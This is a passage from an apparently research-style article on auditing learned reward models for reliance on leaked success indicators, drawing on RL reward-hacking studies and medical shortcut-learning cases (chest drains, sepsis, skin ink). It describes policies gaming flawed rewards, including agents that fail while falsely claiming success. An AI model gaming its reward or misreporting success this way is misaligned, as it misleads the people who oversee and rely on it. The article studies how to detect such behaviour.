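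Saliency maps don't distinguish these cases. Michaud and colleagues point out that the maps give equal weight to all changes in output, even though swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes the policy a great deal and multiplying every reward by a large number doesn't change it at all. They suggested the EPIC distance, which Gleave's team had introduced earlier that year, as a starting point for a better method.

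### Measuring the distance between two rewards

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It compares two reward functions without training a policy. The first step removes any potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(u,a,v) = R(u,a,v) - m(u) + \gamma m(v) - \gamma\bar m$$

Here $m(u)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $u$ and landing in a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. If someone adds shaping to $R$, the terms with $m$ change by the opposite amount, so $C$ stays the same. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

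$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and exactly opposed rewards have a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, which is the true return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. This holds only if the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the best policy for each reward would make.

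That requirement is a serious obstacle for an auditor. So is the need for a reference reward, because outside benchmarks there is usually no known true reward to compare with. Gleave's team demonstrated the coverage problem in a maze experiment with a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

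| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | True return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On transitions from random play alone or expert play alone, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than a learned reward that trained a nearly expert policy. Random play seldom gets around the wall, and expert play doesn't need to go near the false goal. Only a mixture of the two reveals Mirage's flaw, because it both gets around the wall and wanders. A reward model that relies on a success message would look just as good on data where the message is always true.

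*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) pointed out that EPIC's first step queries a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proved that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning a small distance doesn't guarantee small regret relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

### Accurate reward models that trained bad policies

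The Atari and gridworld policies had still worked despite large errors in the reward. Two years later, Tien and colleagues found the opposite. Their reward models looked excellent on test data, but the policies trained on them performed terribly. This happened in three tasks. One was the reaching task with the spinning arm, and in the other two a simulated robot had to feed a patient or scratch an itch on the patient's arm. The team trained each model on 52,326 comparisons, which a program labelled using the true reward.

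| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward given to the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In the last column, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first. In every task, the reward model scored it above the policy that could do the task. This rules out poor optimisation as the main explanation, because the algorithm had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

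In the feeding task, the model rewarded a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. The two agree while the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in most training trajectories. But the signed difference keeps falling when the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward. The resulting weight was small, but speed can vary over a much wider range than the other inputs, so spinning very fast earned more reward than reaching the target. An audit that checks only the size of a weight would miss this.

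Removing inputs with no bearing on the true reward helped in the reaching task, and the benefit grew almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the model had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In the scratching task, neither removing inputs nor adding data nor using a larger network was enough.

In the scratching task, adding an input that indicated whether the robot had just performed a correct scratching motion did help. This outcome indicator was reliable because the simulator computed it. In the feeding task, the team instead hid the information about where the food had gone. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell to 4%, compared with 97.3% for a model that had all the relevant information. Both results support the earlier argument that removing every feature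 close to the outcome can make a reward model worse.

EPIC could have been falsely reassuring here. Tien and colleagues compared reward models trained on clean and on noisy preferences in the feeding task. Over the reward model's own training data, the noisy model was closer to the true reward, with an EPIC distance of 0.136 compared with 0.165 for the clean one. Over the states that the policies visited during training, the clean model was closer, at 0.130 compared with 0.164. The second comparison is more relevant to the policy, but it requires training the policy first, which EPIC was meant to avoid.

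### Why low error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analyze this gap mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They show that if the training data cover every combination of state and action, a small enough average error on the training distribution guarantees low regret for the best policy under the learned reward. But the error needed for this guarantee shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest combination, so in a large environment it becomes too small to reach in practice.

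But for any fixed error tolerance, the test can miss a bad policy if its behaviour is rare enough in the data. Suppose false claims of success appear in 0.5% of the training trajectories, and a reward model gives all of them 1 instead of 0. If the model is otherwise perfect, its average error is 0.005. Yet a policy that always fails and always claims success ties for the highest score under this model. Fluri and colleagues show that penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as developers of language models commonly do, doesn't remove the problem in general.

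This is a worst-case result. Lukas Fluri stresses in a 2025 blog post on the paper that deep learning often does better, and that nobody yet knows how many practical failures have this cause. However, Tien's experiments show that ordinary training can produce the mismatch without an adversary choosing the reward model.

### Frozen reward models and fresh labels

If problems start when a policy reaches behaviour that nobody has labelled, an obvious remedy is to keep labelling. Ibarz and colleagues had tested this in 2018. For each of their nine Atari games, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. It did much worse in three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye),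 where predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed.

The team points to timing as the cause of the exploitation. The models matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit rewards that arrive slightly early or late. The score display was not to blame, since the team had blacked it out. When the team kept training the reward model, annotators saw clips of the exploit as soon as it became common and marked it down. The team found that exploitation persisted only with frozen feedback, although performance sometimes dropped temporarily even with fresh labels.

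A bad reward model can therefore go unnoticed if the policy trained alongside it performs well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this by freezing learned rewards and training new policies on them. In a simulated running task, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of labels fixed. Longer training gave better original policies but worse new ones. This is probably because a policy that is already good produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour every new policy starts with.

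In a small two-room environment, McKinney and colleagues found that a single reward network often assigned high rewards to places absent from its data, and many new policies went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks removed the problem, since their errors in unfamiliar places tended to differ. Averaging probably wouldn't help with a leaked indicator, because all five networks would be trained on the same true success messages and could learn to rely on them.

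Recent work confirms that freezing a learned reward model or critic is risky, with exceptions. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments training language models to solve puzzles, the policy exploited a frozen learned critic within a few hundred updates, however good the critic was at the start. Refitting the critic after every policy update kept its values in a sensible range. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that a frozen reward model was good enough in environments where it already captured the true reward, but led to reward hacking and collapse in one where it did not. Updating was also risky in that study, because policies could exploit a flaw in the observed reward, and a reward model that kept learning from this signal would have learned the flaw.

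Fresh labels thus help only if the indicator doesn't mislead the labeller, and even then they may not be enough. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, labelled them correctly, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The policy remained bad even though test error stayed very low. This may be partly because they were fine-tuning a model that had already learned the wrong features.

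A newer version of the idea uses more targeted labels. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a flawed, hand-written reward. They train a policy on it, collect preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learn a correction to add to the reward. The training loss favours lowering the reward of bad behaviour over raising the reward of good behaviour, and leaves the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the preferences. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. It could in principle correct a learned reward model, but the experiments repaired only hand-written rewards.

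### Failures that rise together with success

In the Atari experiments, the collapse in score made the fault obvious. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a fault that grows while the policy improves. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a frozen model that estimates from video frames and an instruction whether a robot has succeeded. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the simulator's own completion signal as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and these wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

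Robometer had passed the usual accuracy test, with an AUROC of 0.85 for separating successes from failures. But its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, barely better than chance. The overall figure averages the results for each kind of failure, weighted by how common that kind is, and wrong-drawer failures were only about 17% of all failures. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would have been about 0.76.

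Luo and colleagues explain the growth with a standard result about training under a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy makes each trajectory $\tau$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When optimisation is weak, the share $p(c)$ of any class of outcomes $c$ therefore changes at the rate

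$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

A class of outcomes becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both classes were well above the overall average, which was lowered mainly by attempts that achieved nothing. Under stronger optimisation, the very highest scores matter most. In some runs with a more restricted policy, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and the success rate fell, as in the Atari collapses.

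The rule uses only the initial policy's attempts, so the team could make predictions before training, as they did for a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one, and the team compared Robometer's scores for the two. In the one arrangement where Robometer scored wrong stacks higher than correct ones, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. In two other arrangements, where the rule predicted no growth, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The rule's predictions were right in all nine studies, and the team made seven of the nine before training. The check takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while one training run takes 5,040.

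They also changed the reward to test the explanation. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting position, re-rendered the video frames and scored them with Robometer. Wrong-drawer failures now received an average score of 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27, and training no longer made them noticeably more common. Re-rendering the final scene without moving anything back did not fix the problem. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures made up 24.2% of 120 attempts after training on Robometer's ordinary reward and 10.8% after training on the re-rendered one, with almost the same success rate.

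A reward model has to look at the drawers to judge this task, so an open drawer isn't a leaked indicator. But the formula also applies to failed attempts that display one. Suppose that 30% of an agent's attempts succeed, 10% fail with a false claim of success, and 60% fail without one, and that a judge gives these groups 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.45, which is below the 0.6 given to false claims, so false claims will at first become more common, although the judge scores real successes much higher. If instead 60% succeed, 10% make false claims and 30% fail without one, the average is 0.66 and false claims will decline. The judge's reliance on the claim can therefore be harmful when the policy is weak but harmless when it is strong.

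## What does testing separate groups of cases reveal?

By scoring wrong-drawer failures separately, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer performed near chance on them. Stratified testing applies the same approach to an indicator. An auditor groups the test cases by whether the indicator is present and what the true outcome was, then measures performance in each group. The best-developed examples come from medicine, where records contain many signs of how doctors responded to a disease.

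### A worked example

Suppose that an agent's working environment can display a "done" banner, and that an auditor has 1,000 attempts with known outcomes.

| True outcome | Banner | No banner |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 475 | 25 |
| Failure | 25 | 475 |

The discordant cases are the 25 successes without a banner and the 25 failures with one. A reward model that uses only the banner is wrong on these 50 attempts and right on the other 950, so it is 95% accurate overall and 0% accurate on the discordant cases. A second model, which ignores the banner and is right 85% of the time in every group, is ten points less accurate overall. The overall false-pass rate is just as mislading because it also favors the first model, which accepts 25 of the 500 failures (5%), while the second accepts 75 (15%).

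Which model is better depends on how often the banner will be wrong in use. The banner reader is better until discordant cases exceed 15% of attempts. If a policy learns to trigger the banner every time it fails, the banner reader's false-pass rate rises from 5% to 100%, while the other model's stays at 15%.

Most real models will fall somewhere between these two. If the model returns a score $r$, the auditor can compare average scores among attempts with the same true outcome, for instance among failures:

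$$G = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{banner, failure}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{no banner, failure}]$$

Fixing the outcome keeps the banner's link with success out of the comparison, but the two averages still come from different attempts. Let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the scores that an attempt would get with the banner on and off. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$G = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r_1 - r_0 \mid \text{banner, failure}]}_{\text{reliance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r_0 \mid \text{banner, failure}] - \mathbb{E}[r_0 \mid \text{no banner, failure}]}_{\text{other differences between the groups}}$$

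Failures that trigger the banner may, for example, be near misses, which a model would score higher even if it ignored the banner. Separating reliance from other differences between groups is a problem in all the medical studies.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on later X-rays. A model that relies on drains can do well on a hospital's archived X-rays and still be little help for undiagnosed patients.

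In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a labelled class contains unrecognised subgroups on which a model's performance can differ. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

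The team compared the groups by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without. The result for cases without drains matters most to patients because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

The overall AUROC doesn't quite match the weighted average of the other two, 0.91, as it would if every comparison used the same negative cases. The negatives therefore probably differed between groups, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

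Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, used a more controlled design. Each test set had 300 X-rays with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, and 300 with a pneumothorax. They varied only how many of the pneumothorax cases had drains. They trained networks on 4,000 to 24,000 images from CheXpert, another public collection, and tested them on both collections. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three training samples.

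| Pneumothorax cases in the test | CheXpert, 4,000 training images | CheXpert, 24,000 | ChestX-ray14, 4,000 | ChestX-ray14, 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.582 | 0.655 |

Training on six times as much data raised every figure but closed less than a quarter of the gap between the top and bottom rows. When tested on ChestX-ray14 instead of CheXpert, the networks trained on the most data scored 0.036 lower on cases with drains and 0.112 lower on cases without. Drains accompany pneumothorax in both collections, so they transfer better as a cue than whatever else the networks had learned. Testing on data from elsewhere exposes many shortcuts, but here it would lower the overall score without revealing the cause.

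Neither team tested the opposite discordant case, a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax. Such patients are not rare. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 4,758 X-rays and reported drains in 11% of those without a pneumothorax. The two drain studies show that the networks miss more pneumothoraces when the drain is absent, but they don't measure how many false alarms a drain causes. In a reward model, such false alarms would raise the false-pass rate.

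Newer models have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained to match X-rays with radiology reports. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher at detecting pneumothorax when a drain was present, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The sixth showed no such advantage, but on another dataset its AUROC for pneumothorax was only 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from chance. A model that can't do the task may show no gap, so the size of a gap is hard to interpret without the accuracy in each group. Li and colleagues also concluded from a subgroup analysis that the large pretrained models they tested used drains as a shortcut.

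Text can leak the treatment too. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), the ten most useful words for a word-based classifier predicting pneumothorax included "tube" and "pigtail", a type of drain.

### Cutting the record before treatment

An auditor can group a model's repeated predictions by time and count only those made before the indicator appeared. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, did this for the Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a risk score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues took the highest score from each of 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The results below use the hospital's usual alarm threshold.

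| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered at least one of antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. Researchers usually evaluate sepsis prediction models on all predictions made before the criteria are met, and so give them credit for detecting what a doctor already suspected. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and on average suggested starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time set by Sepsis-3, a common definition of sepsis.

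Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is due to thinner records earlier in a stay, not to reliance. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders by the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore split the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders available. The model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew.

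A simple comparison model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same cut, a loss of 0.09, while Epic's model lost 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of what Epic's model gained from signs of treatment, and it is much smaller than the raw fall. The same correction would work for a reward model if the auditor had a reference model without access to the indicator.

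Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, repeated the test on version 2 of Epic's model, using 198,494 hospital visits. They conclude that performance did not fall significantly before treatment. When they cut the record before blood cultures and antibiotics, the AUROC didn't change under two of three definitions of sepsis. But those two definitions already use cultures and antibiotics to set the time of onset, and the main analysis counts only predictions made before onset, so the cut removed almost nothing more. Under the third definition, which sets the onset by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, performance fell slightly.

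A harder test, which cut the record before the first lactate order, lowered the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop could reflect reliance on the doctor's suspicion, but the cut may also have changed the mix of patients. Another measure, which tends to rise when more of the patients have sepsis, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. If the cut left mostly patients sick enough to need a lactate test, those with sepsis would also be harder to tell from those without it.

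How an auditor combines a model's repeated scores can matter as much as the cut. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before onset, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Using the highest score also favours longer records, which have more chances to include a high score. That may partly explain why Kamran's last figure is slightly worse than guessing.

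### When the timing is the indicator

Removing treatments from a model's inputs would still leave signs of the doctor's suspicion, which also affects which tests a patient gets and when. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) used records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to compare, for each type of laboratory test, how well the results and the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same type) predicted three-year survival. Results, timing or both improved on predictions from age, sex and race for 174 types of test. For 118 of these (68%), timing predicted survival better than the results did.

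Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 am test, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count from a 4 pm test and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried. Whether the patient was hospitalized explained only part of the survival pattern.

The study shows that the timing contains usable information, but it does not show that any particular model relies on it. It also suggests that deleting the obvious field may not be enough. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that fills in missing laboratory values before making a prediction. Information about which tests doctors had ordered was still partly available to the predictor after this step, so the paper includes control analyses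 to measure how much that information contributed.

### Matching on many variables at once

Splitting cases into groups becomes impractical when there are many possible indicators. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 groups, most of which would be almost empty. An auditor can instead choose positive and negative cases that are alike in all these variables, so that none of them predicts the outcome in the test set.

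In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network on matched groups of hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. The network's features predicted the scanner model almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00), and they predicted whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority (0.79) about as well as they predicted a fracture (0.78). To find out whether the fracture predictions depended on these variables, the team paired each of the 207 fracture X-rays in the test set with the most similar X-ray without a fracture, then repeated the matching with more variables each time.

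| How the team chose the X-rays without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and on hospital variables such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

The last result is no better than chance, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58. An auditor who matched only on age and sex, as some earlier studies did, would have found nothing wrong.

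Matching can make a test harder for legitimate reasons. Patients who have fallen and are in pain may have other injuries that look like fractures, which could account for some of the drop to 0.67. That explains the drop to 0.52 less convincingly, since the scanner has no bearing on whether a bone is broken. Matching also doesn't lower every model's score. When the team applied it to an Australian hip-fracture model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on.

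The Australian model cropped the X-ray to the hip joint, then examined it at high resolution. Its developers also had about twice as many training images as Badgeley's team, with four times the fracture rate. Badgeley's team shrank whole X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised each in ten numbers, which may have erased fine cracks. These differences fit the earlier calculation, in which an indicator gains weight when the model's other cues explain the labels poorly.

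In the banner example, matching would take 25 attempts from each of the four groups. On these 100 attempts, the banner reader is right 50% of the time and the other model 85%, so the ranking reverses. Matching leaves the other 900 labelled attempts unused.

### How many discordant cases are enough?

The banner reader got none of the 25 failures with a banner right. If its true accuracy on such failures is $p$, the chance of 25 errors in a row is $(1-p)^{25}$. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

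$$(1-p)^{25} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/25} \approx 0.137$$

The true accuracy could therefore be as high as about 14%, which would still be terrible. The uncertainty matters more when a model's accuracy is less extreme. If a model gets 21 of the 25 right, the interval runs from 64% to 95%, which is compatible with heavy reliance on the banner and with none at all. Measuring an accuracy of about 85% to within 5 points takes roughly 200 cases. Since only one failure in 20 has a banner, the auditor would need about 4,000 randomly collected failures to find that many.

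The usual solution is to collect discordant cases deliberately. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), another study of drains, kept one image per patient and prioritized pneumothorax cases and images in which the drain and the diagnosis did not match. Developers of reward models have an advantage over hospitals because they can produce failures on purpose, as some of the contrast suites for robots do. However, overall accuracy on such a collection does not estimate accuracy in use, so an auditor who wants that estimate has to weight each group's accuracy by how common the group is in use.

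Some datasets contain no discordant cases. *Label leakage unmasked* audits models that screen for autism using public questionnaire data. A rule computes each label from the questionnaire score, which the models also receive as an input. Collecting more questionnaires can't separate the score from the label, so an auditor would need an independent outcome, such as a clinician's diagnosis. The same would be true of agent attempts if someone had labelled an attempt a success whenever it had a banner.

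### Groups that differ in difficulty

A model can perform differently across groups even without a leaked indicator. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The simplest explanation is that subtle fractures are harder to see.

A gap in performance between groups of cases may have a cause other than reliance on a leaked indicator. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* reports that a model caught 97.5% of sepsis cases in which staff ordered screening within 30 minutes of triage, and 76% of the rest. The model made these predictions from information available at triage, so its input probably didn't include most of the screening orders. More likely, the cases that were obvious to staff were also easier for the model to detect.

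Size doesn't seem to explain why CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier, does better on pneumothoraces with drains. Larger pneumothoraces are easier to see, and doctors might be more likely to drain them, so *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* grouped cases by size as well as by drain. CheXNet did poorly without drains at every size, and much better when the cases had drains. Li and colleagues' counts for their dataset also weigh against size as the explanation. Of the pneumothoraces with drains, 26% were in the smallest quarter by volume, compared with 22% of those without. The drained ones were slightly smaller, perhaps because the drains were shrinking them.

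These checks rule out size as the explanation, but cases with and without drains may differ in other ways that nobody recorded. Changing only the drain in a given X-ray would show whether it affects the model's output. Researchers have begun to do this with generated images, which the next section covers.

### Indicators without labels

All of these tests require knowing which cases contain the indicator. Public X-ray collections seldom record drains, so *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* used 6,434 X-rays that radiologists had annotated for drains and for pneumothorax size and location. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues showed that annotators don't have to be experts. Two data science students with no experience of medical images learned to recognise drains from published guides, labelled images independently and discarded those they couldn't agree on.

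Using a trained detector takes less work than labelling cases by hand. The one in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall. Even at that accuracy, labelling errors can distort the result for a small group. Suppose a banner detector is wrong on 3% of attempts. Of the 475 failures without a banner, it would put about 14 in the banner group, alongside about 24 that belong there. The banner reader would then appear to be 37% accurate in this group instead of 0%.

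*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* keeps only images with very high or very low detector scores. This leaves fewer mislabeled images in each group, but the remaining drains may be mostly conspicuous ones, which a model could rely on more than faint ones. For reward models, the difficulty of sorting cases into groups depends on the indicator. A text search can find a banner with fixed wording, but finding claims of success in an agent's own words requires a reader.

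Finding an indicator that nobody suspects is harder still. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three approaches. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, but they will miss any they haven't thought of. They can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the drains were found, but they may miss a rare subgroup. The third approach is to cluster cases automatically by the network's internal features and compare error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate images with metal hardware from the rest, as 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other contained hardware.

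*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering has a more basic weakness, because training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its task. Differences in how a hospital took the images may therefore cause errors without forming visible clusters. A leaked indicator should be easier to find by clustering, because a network must represent an indicator in some form to rely on it. But clusters are unlabeled, so someone still has to look at the cases in each one and work out what they have in common.

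## What do counterfactual edits reveal, and when can an edit be trusted?

Stratified testing compares different cases, so a gap between groups may reflect something other than the indicator. A counterfactual edit avoids this problem by comparing a case with a copy in which only the indicator differs. The hand-made gridworld screens in the first reward-model audits were simple edits of this kind. With such an edit, the term for other differences between the groups drops out of the earlier formula for the score gap between failures with and without a banner, leaving only reliance. However, it is hard to change the indicator without changing anything else.

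### The procedure

The auditor chooses an indicator and makes two copies of each case $x_i$. The edited copy $x_i^e$ has the indicator added or removed. The control copy $x_i^c$ has a control edit, which is of similar size but leaves the indicator alone. The auditor scores all three versions and subtracts the effect of the control edit from the effect of the real one. Over $n$ cases, the mean shift is

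$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[r(x_i^e)-r(x_i)\big]-\big[r(x_i^c)-r(x_i)\big]\Big)$$

The auditor also reports how many decisions flip. If $D(x)$ is the model's decision, such as accept or reject, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the excess flip rate is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[D(x_i^e)\neq D(x_i)\big]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[D(x_i^c)\neq D(x_i)\big]$$

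For a reward model that only ranks attempts, a flip is a change in which of two attempts scores higher.

Suppose an auditor adds a "done" banner to 200 failed attempts and, as a control, a battery notice of the same size. The average score is 0.30 without either, 0.52 with the banner and 0.34 with the notice, so $S = 0.22 - 0.04 = 0.18$. The banner flips 50 decisions (25%) and the notice flips 8 (4%), so $F$ is 21 percentage points. If the model originally accepted 20 of the failures, and 48 of the banner's 50 flips are from reject to accept, the false-pass rate rises from 10% to 33%.

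Insertions and removals need separate averages. If a model relies on the banner, adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score, so a pooled average could be near zero. The mean absolute change avoids this cancellation, but it also counts random changes unrelated to the indicator.

### Ink on the skin

The simplest edits are physical. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a neural network for recognising melanoma that was approved in Europe as a medical device. Doctors often mark suspicious lesions with violet ink, so ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. The team photographed 130 lesions without ink and then with it, and also cropped the ink out of the images.

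| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, but the AUROC fell by less than 0.05. The ink raised scores for moles and melanomas alike, so their ranking changed little while many moles crossed the threshold. A judge that accepts work above a fixed score could fail in the same way with little change in its AUROC.

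Performance was better on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may also have removed other distractions around the lesion. Cropping the unmarked images in the same way would measure this effect. A similar mark in a colour that surgeons don't use would be a useful control for the ink itself.

### Editing with an image generator

An auditor can't remove a patient's pacemaker to take a second X-ray, so researchers edit the image instead. Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise gradually. A program edits an X-ray by adding noise until some detail is lost, then removing the noise while steering the result towards a text description or a chosen class.

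Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, steered the diffusion process with a classifier that recognised the device they wanted to add or remove. A penalty kept the result close to the original. In the second half of the process, they also restored every region that had barely changed.

They tried this on diagnostic classifiers whose bias they had set in advance. Each diagnosis had three training sets, in which 100%, 75% and 50% of the diseased patients had the device. At 50%, the device carries no information about the disease. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of disease for two of the device-and-diagnosis pairs.

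| Device and diagnosis | Diseased training cases with the device | AUROC, same mix as training | AUROC, balanced test set | Change on removal | Change on insertion | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
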